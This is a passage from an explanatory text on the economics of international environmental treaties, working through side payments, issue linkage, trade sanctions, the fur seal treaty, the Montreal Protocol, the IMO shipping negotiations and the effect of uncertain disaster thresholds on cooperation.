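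Heitzig's result seems to contradict the table, in which a treaty of ten loses members. The results differ because cancelling an agreement in Heitzig's model ends it for everyone, whereas the other members of a real treaty can usually carry on. The model also assumes that countries can make unlimited payments to one another.

### Which remedies are most robust

The case for modest targets is the most robust to changes in assumptions. Finus found that they produced larger treaties under two different forms of payoffs, and Harstad extended the result to countries that also invest in technology. Modest targets also make compliance easier. If any cheating ends the treaty permanently, countries will meet fully ambitious targets only if they value the next period at least half as much as the present. In Harstad's model, a ninth is enough when the target is modest enough to attract ten countries.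 The main requirement is that members adjust their abatement when one of them leaves.

A minimum participation clause is the next most dependable remedy if the minimum is close to full membership and governments believe the others won't waive it. Experiments give that belief some support, but only among people playing for small sums. The threat of a short treaty is less dependable because it fails if countries can build cheap clean technology quickly or if the treaty also regulates investment. The fear of further departures is the least dependable, since the other members may stay when one country leaves.

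## Paying reluctant countries to join

A country that would lose by joining a treaty may still sign if the countries that gain from its membership pay it. This payment, called a transfer or side payment, can be money, technology or, in a 1911 treaty on seal hunting, animal skins. A transfer only moves payoff from one member to another, so it helps when some members have more than they need to stay in the treaty and others have less.

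### A test for transfers

As in weakest-link agreements, payments can keep every member in only if the members' joint payoff is at least the sum of what each would get by leaving while the others stayed. Otherwise, however the money is divided, at least one member would be better off outside. *Transferable and non transferable utility implementations of coalitional stability* (Kornek, Lessmann and Tulkens, 2014) uses the usual name for this condition, potential internal stability.

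When countries are identical, any treaty with more than three members fails the test. In the running example, four signatories get 14 each, or 56 in total. Each would get 15.5 by leaving, so they would need 62 to keep everyone in. Paying one of them to stay takes money from others who already want to leave. In a treaty of ten, the members have 500 in total and would need 815.

### Payers and hosts

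The ten countries now fall into two groups, payers and hosts. Payers value each unit of abatement at 3 but cannot abate. Hosts get no benefit from abatement, but each can abate *a* units at a cost of *a*²/2. Without a treaty nobody abates, and every country gets a payoff of 0.

| Payers | Hosts | Abatement by each host | Joint payoff if all join | Sum of what each would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
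| 1 | 9 | 3 | 40.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 283.5 | 378 |

With one payer, each of the nine hosts abates 3 units at a cost of 4.5. Their 27 units are worth 81 to the payer, which can cover the hosts' total cost of 40.5 and keep the rest. A host that leaves gets nothing, and the payer would also get nothing if it left, because no one else would pay the hosts.

Paying the hosts moves free-riding from them to the payers, because a payer can leave and still benefit from the units the others buy. If one of two payers leaves, the other still buys 3 units from each of the eight hosts, and the country that left gets those 24 units, worth 72, for free. The treaty produces barely enough to give each payer 72 and cover the hosts' costs. If one of three payers leaves, it gets 126 from the 42 units the other two buy. The three would therefore need 378 in total to stay, far more than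 the treaty produces.

However many hosts there are, the test is met if and only if there are at most two payers. If there are three, two will pay and the third will free-ride. This smaller treaty still achieves 89 per cent of the gain from full cooperation, compared with 12 per cent for the treaty of three identical countries. The share falls to 64 per cent with five payers and five hosts, because three of the payers then contribute nothing.

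More general models give similar results. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) studied countries that differ in either abatement costs or environmental damage. Larger differences led to more cooperation in the model, but only when countries could pay one another. *The Impact of Heterogeneity among Countries on Stability* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2018) found that without payments, differences in damage can break up a treaty that identical countries would have kept.

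Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations*, applied the test to space debris. They modelled twelve countries or groups of countries that can each pay to bring down their old satellites. Transfers followed economist Matthew McGinty's rule, which gives each member what it would get by leaving and then divides the surplus. Of the 4,096 possible coalitions, 1,280 were stable. The best stable coalition combined the three largest launchers with the three smallest and brought down 46 per cent as many satellites as full cooperation would. The benefit of removing a satellite was an illustrative figure, so the result shows that the method can work but does not predict how many countries would sign.

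### Chander and Tulkens's rule

The test allows many ways to divide the money. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, proposed a specific one. Each country recovers the cost of the abatement it adds under the treaty, then pays a share of everyone's costs in proportion to how much it values abatement. Let *C*ᵢ be the cost that country *i* adds, *C* the total of these costs, *v*ᵢ the value to country *i* of one more unit of abatement, and *V* the sum of these values. Country *i* receives

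*C*ᵢ − (*v*ᵢ/*V*) × *C*

and pays if the result is negative. With three payers and seven hosts, each host abates 9 units and receives exactly its cost of 40.5. Each payer contributes 94.5 towards abatement worth 189 to it, for a net gain of 94.5. The hosts get none of the surplus. A treaty can make the same transfers without cash by giving hosts extra emission permits to sell, and Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, argued that the Kyoto Protocol's allowances played this role.

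A payer that left would get 126 if the others carried on, so the rule alone does not keep it in the agreement. Chander and Tulkens assumed instead that when a country leaves, the whole coalition dissolves and each country acts alone. The payer would then get 0, and full cooperation is stable. Under this assumption, the agreement is in the core, meaning no country or group of countries can do better by breaking away.

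This threat faces the same objection as the grim strategy, because carrying it out would hurt the countries that make it. If one of the three payers left, the other nine countries could still earn 126 together by continuing to cooperate. For this kind of reason, Barrett did not consider the threat credible. Finus added that a theory with such a severe punishment can't explain why real cooperation so often fails.

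Chander and Tulkens replied that the others would be irrational to tolerate the departure of a country that abates a lot or pays a lot. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defended the assumption by supposing that countries are farsighted. In the example, each remaining payer gets 63 a year by continuing without the third country and would get 94.5 if it returned. If one year without any treaty were enough to bring it back, the two would accept the lost year as long as they valued a payoff next year at more than two thirds of the same payoff this year. But they could restart their smaller treaty at any time, and if the third country expects them to, it has no reason to return.

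The rule also rewards countries for understating their interest in abatement. Suppose one of the three payers claims to value a unit at 1 instead of 3. The treaty's target is then 7 units from each host, and this payer's contribution falls from 94.5 to 24.5. Its true payoff rises from 94.5 to 122.5, while the combined payoff of all countries falls from 283.5 to 269.5. Chander and Tulkens acknowledged that the rule has this weakness, at least until countries reach full cooperation. McGinty's rule needs similar information, because negotiators have to know what each country would get by leaving.

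### What climate models found

Calibrated models replace the invented payoffs with estimates for real regions. Finus reported that no coalition was stable without transfers in STACO, a model that divides the world into twelve regions. China would have had to cut a lot because its cuts were cheap, but it would have gained little, while the European Union would have gained a lot and cut little.

The model then gave each member its no-agreement payoff plus a share of the coalition's gain, with six different rules for setting the shares.

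| Members share the gain by | Stable coalition | Cut in world emissions | Share of the gain from full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | United States, Central and Eastern Europe, energy exporters, China | 8.6% | 36% |
| Economic output | European Union, China | 7.3% | 24% |
| Equal shares | Central and Eastern Europe, China, India | 5.9% | 13% |
| Low income per person | China, India | 5.5% | 9% |
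| Population | Energy exporters, China | 5.2% | 6% |
| Low emissions | Brazil with either China or Central and Eastern Europe | 4.6–4.8% | 1–2% |

Emissions would be 4.6 per cent lower than with no climate policy if there were no treaty, and 21.4 per cent lower under full cooperation.

The rules that most favour rich countries and large emitters did best, and the rules based on fairness to poorer countries did worst. The test suggests that this is because rich regions value abatement most and so gain most by letting others pay for it. If a rule leaves them little of the surplus, they have no reason to stay. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a fair division and one that keeps the main payers in the agreement.

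None of the six rules adjusts a region's share to what it would get by leaving, so transfers that did might support larger coalitions. Finus also advised drawing only qualitative conclusions from such models, though a second climate model led to similar conclusions. In practice, governments don't always pay the transfers they promise. In 2004 Finus noted a large backlog of payments under environmental protocols that provide for transfers.

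### Paying countries that stay outside

In the examples so far, a country has to join the treaty to be paid. Signatories may also pay outsiders for individual projects, such as replacing a coal-fired power station. Once membership is settled, both sides can gain from such a deal. Hoel and Schneider warned in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (1997) that the prospect of these payments can make countries less willing to sign. Signatories pay for their own emissions cuts and also cover the cost of outsiders' cuts.

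In their model, staying out also damages a country's reputation, and the damage grows as more countries sign. Many countries therefore sign without being paid. In an example with 20 countries, 14 sign if the treaty rules out payments to outsiders, but only three sign if it allows them.

The same kind of payment helps in the running example, which has no such reputational cost. Two signatories abate 2 units each and pay each of the eight outsiders 2 to abate 3 units instead of 1. A third country would get 22 by signing and 25.5 by staying out, so it stays out.

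| | Signatories without payments | Signatories with payments | Result without payments | Result with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel and Schneider's example, where the ideal cut is 30% | 14 | 3 | Emissions fall by 15% | Emissions fall by 6% |
| Running example | 3 | 2 | 16 units of abatement | 28 units of abatement |

Payments to outsiders do harm when they replace effort that countries would have made unpaid, so they do little harm when few countries would have signed without them. Hoel and Schneider kept the reputational cost of staying out the same with and without payments, but noted that an official payment system could make staying out more respectable, which would further weaken the incentive to sign.

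### The fur seal treaty of 1911

Fur seals in the North Pacific breed on a few islands and spend much of the year at sea. In the late nineteenth century, Canadian and Japanese ships increasingly hunted them in open water. According to FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, this wasteful practice had brought the seals close to extinction by about 1900. The countries that owned the breeding islands could manage the hunt on land, but they could not stop foreign ships from hunting on the high seas.

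A first attempt failed in 1897. The United States, Japan and Russia signed a convention that could take effect only if Britain, which conducted Canada's foreign relations, also joined. Britain refused, as the University of Oregon's *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* records.

All four signed the *Convention between the United States and other Powers* (1911), which banned hunting seals at sea and divided the skins taken on land.

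| Owner of the herd | Main breeding place | Skins the owner gave to others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pribilof Islands | 15% each to Canada and Japan |
| Russia | Commander Islands | 15% each to Canada and Japan |
| Japan | Robben Island | 10% each to the United States, Canada and Russia |

Each owner kept 70 per cent of its skins. Canada and Japan gave up hunting at sea, but they now had a stake in the herds' recovery because they would receive more skins as the total grew. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, to be repaid in skins, so both were paid something before the herds recovered.

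An owner might have avoided sharing skins by stopping the hunt on its islands. If the United States stopped its hunt to protect the herd, it had to pay Britain and Japan $10,000 a year each, which it could later recover in skins. It could stop paying if the American herd fell below 100,000 seals. After the first five years, Russia and Japan could not freely suspend their hunts unless their herds became very small.

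In terms of the earlier example, the owners of the herds were the payers, the countries that hunted at sea were the hosts, and Japan was both. The convention treated the herds as separate, and the United States could not rely on Russia to pay for protecting the seals of the Pribilof Islands. Each herd therefore had a single main payer, which is the easiest case for transfers.

The payments needed other rules to support them. Any party's officers could seize ships caught hunting at sea and hand them over to the ships' own government for trial. All four countries also banned imports of skins taken at sea, which made it less profitable for ships from other countries to start hunting. In *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, Barrett listed the ban on hunting at sea and the sharing of skins alongside measures to enforce participation and compliance and to deter newcomers.

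The threat that Chander and Tulkens assumed is also more believable for seal hunting than for climate change. If one country went back to hunting at sea, the others' restraint would mostly leave more seals for its ships. FAO expected that ending the treaty would bring back unrestricted hunting and leave all four countries worse off. After the first fourteen years, any party could end the 1911 convention for all of them by giving a year's notice.

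Japan withdrew on 23 October 1940, according to the UK Parliament's *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia*. A new treaty in 1957 restored the main bargain, under which the United States and the Soviet Union again gave Canada and Japan 15 per cent of their skins.

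## Tying the treaty to trade and other issues

The fur seal treaty combined payments with a ban on importing skins taken at sea. The ban is an example of issue linkage, which makes cooperation on one issue depend on cooperation on another. Members of a climate treaty cannot stop outsiders from benefiting from a stable climate, but they can withhold low tariffs or new technology. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* describes transfers and linkage as probably the most popular remedies for small coalitions. Linkage has a practical advantage over transfers because governments rarely pay one another in cash, as Conconi (2018) notes in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*.

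### Joining two games that fail alone

Folmer, van Mouche and Ragland (1993), in *Interconnected games and international environmental problems*, proposed linking issues as an alternative to side payments. Suppose cleaning up a river would cost country A 3 and be worth 5 to country B downstream. Opening B's market to A's farmers would cost B 3 and be worth 5 to A. Neither country acts if the two issues stay separate. Repetition doesn't help, because B has nothing to withhold from A over the river and A has nothing to withhold from B over the market. If the issues are linked, each country can make its favour conditional on the other's. Each gains 2 if both act, while a country that acts alone loses 3 and the other gains 5.

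| | B opens its market | B keeps it closed |
|---|---|---|
| A cleans the river | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| A pollutes | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the bargain would still fail if the countries met only once. But when they meet every year, each now has future gains to lose by breaking it. If A pollutes, it gets 5 instead of 2 this year and 0 instead of 2 in every later year. A keeps the bargain if it values a payoff next year at 60 per cent or more of the same payoff this year.

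### When linkage helps and when it does harm

The economist Giovanni Maggi's 2016 survey, *Issue Linkage*, distinguishes three kinds:

- Enforcement linkage: countries punish a violation of one agreement by withdrawing benefits under another.
- Participation linkage: countries that refuse to join one agreement face sanctions on another issue.
- Negotiation linkage: governments settle several issues in a single bargain.

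*The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022) reports that Maggi found none of the three kinds of linkage worthwhile if the issues are alike and do not affect one another. The example below shows why this holds for enforcement linkage. It assumes that a country values next year's payoff at 80 per cent of this year's, so losing 1 in every later year is as bad as losing 4 today.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating now | Value today of later losses | Does it hold? |
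|---|---|---|---|
| Environment alone | 10 | 8 | No |
| Strong trade agreement alone | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| Environment linked to strong trade agreement | 14 | 20 | Yes |
| Two identical environmental agreements, linked | 20 | 16 | No |
| Weak trade agreement alone | 11 | 12 | Yes |
| Environment linked to weak trade agreement | 21 | 20 | No |

Linking two identical agreements doubles both the temptation to cheat and the punishment, so it doesn't change whether a country cheats. Linkage helps when the trade agreement is strong, because its punishment is larger than needed to deter cheating on trade and the excess can deter cheating on the environmental treaty. If the trade agreement is weak, a country cheats on both issues, and linkage destroys cooperation that would have survived without it.

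Even a strong trade agreement may have little deterrence left to enforce an environmental treaty if governments have already used it to push tariffs as low as they can. Conconi describes a 2005 model by Nuno Limão in which linking the two issues then improves cooperation on one at the expense of the other if the policies are independent. Cooperation on both can improve if the policies reinforce each other, which in the model requires strong cross-border pollution and governments that give little weight to industries competing with imports.

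Participation linkage can also backfire. Conconi and Carlo Perroni found in 2002 that requiring countries to cooperate on both trade and the environment is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small relative to those in trade. When environmental compliance is expensive and a country would gain little by free-riding on a partial treaty, it may prefer to stay out of both agreements.

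A linked agreement also prevents countries from leaving only the part they dislike. Suppose the trade part is worth 4 to a country. If the environmental part turns out to cost the country 2, it stays in both. If the cost turns out to be 6, it leaves both, and its partners lose a trade agreement it would otherwise have kept. Vaaßen describes a 2022 model by Van Long and colleagues in which this risk often leads countries to prefer separate agreements.

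Broad negotiations are also more complicated. If each of two agreements has four possible combinations of strategies, a joint agreement has 16. Governments may disagree about the order of talks. Brian Copeland showed in 2000 that exporters of pollution-intensive goods may want a binding free-trade deal before they discuss global pollution, because it strengthens their position in the later talks. Importers may want to negotiate both at once.

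Direct evidence on how often linkage works is scarce because samples are small and linkage is hard to identify. Vaaßen cites Paul Poast's study of military alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, which found that offers to link trade and security made agreement more likely. Alliance members can deny the benefits of an alliance to outsiders, so this finding may not apply to global public goods.

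### Sharing technology only with members

Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco proposed linking environmental treaties to joint research whose results members could keep to themselves. In the running example, a signatory in a treaty of *m* countries gains (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3)/2 by leaving. Suppose each member's research is worth *k* to every other member. A country that leaves then loses *k*(*m* − 1), so it stays if

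*k* ≥ (*m* − 3)/2

| Value of each partner's research, *k* | Stable number of signatories | Total abatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 16 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 7 | 52 |
| 3.5 | 10 | 100 |

The research becomes more attractive as the club grows, which offsets the growing temptation to free-ride. But members have to be willing to exclude outsiders. If the research makes abatement cheaper, members would benefit from letting outsiders use it, since outsiders would then pollute less. The threat of exclusion is more credible when the research is unrelated to pollution. Firms may also object to sharing valuable inventions with too many competitors, in which case the best research club would be smaller than the best treaty.

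### Why a trade threat needs enough members

According to Conconi, Barrett's *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997) was the first formal model of using trade to encourage participation in an environmental treaty. Nordhaus's proposed climate club, whose members would put tariffs on imports from non-members, follows the same principle. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) showed in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that such proposals depend heavily on whether outsiders retaliate.

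In a ten-country example of the model, contributing to the public good costs a country 5 and gives every country 2, so a contributor loses 3 on balance. A country that imposes a tariff on a partner gains 0.5, and the partner loses 1.5. If both impose tariffs, each loses 1. Treaty members contribute, trade freely with one another and impose tariffs on outsiders.

| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining if outsiders cannot retaliate | Gain from joining if outsiders retaliate |
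|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −12 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −6 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 6 |

Without retaliation, joining is a dominant strategy, and even a single member gains because it can tax imports from nine countries without facing tariffs in return. With retaliation, the first member ends up in nine tariff wars. A country then gains from joining only if more than six others have joined, which makes this a stag hunt with a tipping point. Nordhaus assumed that countries would agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg considered such a promise not credible, because the prospect of retaliation normally keeps countries from raising tariffs.

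The members' threat also becomes more credible as their number grows. If only three countries join, each gains 1 from their joint contributions but loses 7 in tariff wars with the seven outsiders, so they would do better to drop the tariffs. If nine join, each gains 13 and loses only 1.

A minimum participation clause can get countries past the tipping point. If the treaty takes effect only once seven countries have joined, none risks a tariff war before then, and each remaining country gains by joining afterwards. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a rule of this kind in the laboratory. Groups tried linkage less often when it required enough votes to reach the tipping point than when one player's vote could impose it on the whole group, but they coordinated more successfully and earned more overall.

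### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which in 1987 were common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. The first version required industrial countries to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level and halve it by the late 1990s. Later amendments required them to stop using CFCs almost entirely by 1996. Before the protocol could take effect, at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption had to ratify it. It took effect in January 1989.

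Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They later banned imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, and judged it impractical. Non-members that could show they met the same limits were exempt. The exemption made the restrictions easier to defend under international trade law, which allows measures to protect health or natural resources if they do not discriminate arbitrarily.

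The treaty's trade restrictions kept CFC producers from moving to a country outside the treaty and selling to members from there. They also cost outsiders more as the treaty grew, because outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the minimum participation clause as a way of reaching the tipping point. They cite a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that, because of the trade restrictions, early ratification by some countries led others to ratify.

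Developing countries used few CFCs in the 1980s but expected to need many more refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The fund's first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol, which China did in 1991 and India in 1992. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million. About 30 countries belonged to the protocol when it took effect, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

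Substitutes also cost less than expected. The United States Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that halving CFC use would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993, it put the cost of eliminating CFCs by 1996 at $2.45 per kilogram.

Economists disagree about how much the Montreal Protocol affected emissions at first. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997) that the early cuts did not require cooperation. They found that reductions in CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the protocol's main limits took effect, were consistent with each country deciding on its own how much to cut. On this view, the first version of the protocol mostly recorded what governments were already prepared to do.

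The EPA's cost-benefit analysis from 1988 supports this for the United States.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States makes the protocol's cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| All members make the cuts | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Unilateral cuts were worth about 65 times their cost to the United States, so it had no reason to free-ride. But it stood to gain another $2,202 billion if the other countries took part. This made the Multilateral Fund an excellent investment and explains why the United States wanted trade restrictions even though it would have acted alone.

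Murdoch and Sandler's evidence therefore applies mainly to the first cuts by countries that wanted to make them anyway. It doesn't show that China, India and other developing countries would have given up CFCs on the same schedule without payments or the threat of trade restrictions. Barrett judged that the Montreal Protocol sustains almost full cooperation and pointed out that the Kyoto Protocol had no comparable way to deter free-riding. Because the Montreal Protocol used payments and trade restrictions together, it is hard to tell how many countries either would have attracted alone.

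Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances that the Montreal Protocol bans. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, the world lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065 without any regulation of CFCs. That figure overstates the treaty's effect, since the United States and other countries would have regulated CFCs without it.

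Trade restrictions on outsiders also do little to stop members from cheating in secret. Emissions of CFC-11, which all members should have stopped producing by 2010, rose after 2012. Atmospheric measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the rise became public in 2018.

### Threats against a shipping agreement

Linkage gives power to whoever controls valuable markets, including governments that oppose an agreement. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. Shipping produces about 3 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, and the framework would make ships use progressively cleaner fuel or pay for missing the targets. Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, put the expected revenue at up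 to $15 billion a year from 2030.

The framework would amend MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships. MARPOL benefited from linkage when it introduced new standards for oil tankers, because coastal states could bar noncompliant tankers from their ports.

On 10 October 2025, a week before the planned vote on adoption, the United States threatened to retaliate against any country that supported the framework, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. The possible measures included tariffs, sanctions and, as Mcarthur (2025) reported in *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, visa restrictions. On 17 October, countries voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. IMO (2025) announced that the countries would use the time to work towards consensus.

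Suppose the framework is worth 2 to a small country, and defying the United States would cost it 3 in lost trade. The threat can succeed because the country would rather lose the framework than the trade. It may give in even if the framework is worth more than 3, because its vote will probably not decide the outcome, while the penalty falls on it alone. The supporters would have been safer together, because punishing sixty countries would cost the United States much more than punishing one, but none could be sure the others would hold firm.

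The votes don't show how many countries changed their minds because of the threats. Singapore proposed the delay, and some delegates thought more time would help them reach a consensus. The American government claimed the result as its own victory and kept pressing other countries. Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*, described a draft diplomatic cable that urged countries to stop considering the framework and said the United States would "not tolerate" a fund financed by carbon revenue. Liberia and Panama, two major ship registries that had voted for the delay, joined Argentina in sponsoring an alternative with no direct carbon fee.

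The framework survived for most of 2026. It came through talks in September largely intact (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). At a preparatory meeting in late November, a majority of the states that spoke still supported its main features, but they could not agree on a text with the remaining states (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026). The IMO then gave the day reserved for the adoption vote to its regular committee (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026).

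The meeting ended on 4 December 2026 without adopting the framework. Countries instead approved an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) compared it with the original.

| | Framework approved in April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets for cleaner fuel | Two levels, with limits set for 2028 to 2035 | One level at first, splitting into two at an unspecified date, with limits still to be negotiated |
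| Ships that miss the targets | Pay, with the money going to a fund that also supports developing countries | May instead invest in projects to decarbonize shipping and earn a return |
| Entry into force | 2027 | 2029 at the earliest, with compliance from 2030 |

A delegate told Carbon Brief that if shipowners choose the projects and expect a profit, small island states will be the last to benefit. Those states had already compromised by accepting the original framework instead of the flat levy they wanted. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would have made the rules harder to implement (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Negotiations on the new text will resume in April 2027.

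The delay does harm even if countries eventually agree. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warned that shipowners keep ordering vessels that will burn fossil fuels for decades. Supporters still have some leverage because the European Union already charges large ships for their carbon emissions, and the United States wants regional charges like this to end. According to an environmental group that Schonhardt quoted, the European Union could change its rules only if a global measure were at least as strong.

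## Allowing for a disaster threshold whose position is unknown

Negotiators can use payments and trade restrictions to change what countries gain by cooperating, but the risk of a sudden disaster might change those gains without their intervention. The running example assumes that every unit of pollution does the same harm, but an ice sheet may collapse once warming passes a certain point, and a fish stock may die out once it falls below a certain size. DeCanio and Fremstad thought that a severe enough catastrophe would make climate change a stag hunt. Whether they are right depends on how precisely governments know where the threshold lies.

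### How a known threshold changes the game

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, added a threshold to payoffs like those in the running example. If total abatement falls short of the threshold, every country suffers an extra loss *X*. Suppose the ten countries need 150 units to prevent the disaster. If each abates 15, each gets 150 − 112.5 = 37.5. If they ignore the threshold, they do best by abating 10 units each, and each gets 50 − *X*. Preventing the disaster is therefore worthwhile for the group if *X* is at least 12.5.

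A single country needs a stronger incentive to do its share. If the other nine abate 15 units each, the tenth can also abate 15 and get a payoff of 37.5, or it can abate 1 unit, let the disaster happen and get 135.5 − *X*. It does its share only if *X* is at least 98.

| Loss from the disaster, *X* | The countries' problem |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | The disaster costs too much to prevent, and gradual damage remains a prisoner's dilemma |
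| 12.5 to 98 | All would gain by preventing the disaster, but each would gain by cutting back: a prisoner's dilemma |
| 98 or more | Each does its share if it expects the others to: a stag hunt |

In the stag hunt, a country that abates slightly less triggers a disaster that it also suffers, so it gains nothing by free-riding. Every country abating 1 unit is also an equilibrium, because no country can make up the missing 140 units alone. Barrett showed that in this case a treaty can move all countries to the better equilibrium and keep them all in the treaty.

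The middle row exists only because abatement also reduces gradual damage. A country that lets the disaster happen still benefits from the others' 135 units. Without that benefit, the group and the single country would both need *X* to be at least 112.5.

### Why an uncertain threshold is worse than an uncertain loss

Uncertainty about the size of the loss changes little. If the loss *X* is equally likely to be 50 or 150, its average is 100. A government that considers only the average will still do its share, and a cautious one has even more reason to.

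Now suppose governments know the loss, *X*, but not the threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units. To rule out the disaster, each country has to abate 20 units. The last of these costs it 20, brings it 1 in ordinary benefits and lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point. A country will provide that unit only if one hundredth of *X* is at least 19, so *X* has to be at least 1,900. Because the unit benefits all ten countries, it is worthwhile for the group as long as *X* is at least 100.

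| Position of the threshold | Loss at which the group should rule out the disaster | Loss at which each country does its share if the others do |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 12.5 | 98 |
| 145 to 155 | 15.1 | 145 |
| 140 to 160 | 18 | 300 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 1,900 |

For losses between the two columns, countries agree that they should prevent the disaster but don't. Barrett's example with twenty countries has an even sharper jump, from 421 when the threshold is exactly 600 to 8,703 when it lies between 590 and 610. The method used for the table gives only 590 instead of 8,703, so the published jump looks too large, though the figure still rises.

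A threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere within fixed limits is a favourable case, because countries know an amount of abatement that is certainly enough. If the probability instead declines gradually without reaching zero, no amount is completely safe, and countries have no obvious target to agree on. Martin Weitzman had argued that extreme climate losses, though improbable, could be so bad that almost any spending to reduce the risk is justified. Barrett pointed out that each country would then want to spend without limit even if no other did, so countries would not need a treaty. In Barrett's own model, which gives less weight to extreme losses, the probability of extreme thresholds makes little difference to cooperation.

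### Six players and 120 euros

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues turned this problem into a laboratory game called the collective-risk dilemma. Six players each received 40 euros and, in each of ten rounds, put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account without talking to the others. If the account held at least 120 euros at the end, players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version. Ten groups played each version.

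| Risk of loss | Payoff if everyone pays 20 euros | Expected payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 36 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, groups were right not to reach the target, since they could expect to earn more by risking the loss. At 50 per cent the two outcomes were worth the same on average. Only the failures at 90 per cent were clearly mistakes. At that risk, a player who pays 20 euros expects to keep 2 euros if the group fails, compared with 4 for a player who pays nothing, but keeps 20 if the group succeeds. Paying therefore makes sense if the chance that the others will do their part is greater than one in nine.

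Barrett thought these groups failed mainly because they could not communicate. If one player refused to join a treaty, the other five could commit to contributing only 84 euros. The player who refused would then have to pay 36 euros and keep 4, or let the group fail and keep an expected 4. Joining would have left that player with 20.

This works only if the five commit first. If the sixth player first convincingly refuses to pay anything, the five do better by paying 24 euros each and keeping 16 than by failing. Milinski and Innocenti, in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, observed this in 90 groups that played the game in pounds with a 90 per cent risk. About a third of the 540 students paid less than their fair share. Others usually made up the difference, and most groups reached the target, but groups with more of these free-riders were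 more likely to fail.

Milinski and Innocenti also tested whether smaller disasters along the way would make groups more careful. In 60 of the groups, players lost money whenever the account was behind schedule after the second, fourth, sixth or eighth round. Of these groups, 39 fell behind at least once. They paid more just before a loss was due and less afterwards. About as many reached the final target as in the groups without early losses.

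### How much uncertainty is too much

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested Barrett's theory with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at 1 euro each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but each player lost 15 euros if the group bought fewer than 150. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

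| What players did not know | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average proposal for the group | Average pledges, added up | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| The loss (10 to 20 euros) | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Players who didn't know the threshold proposed more than those who did, but bought about half as much. Most of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of players who knew the threshold kept their word. Both failures in the first row happened because a single player bought far fewer chips than promised.

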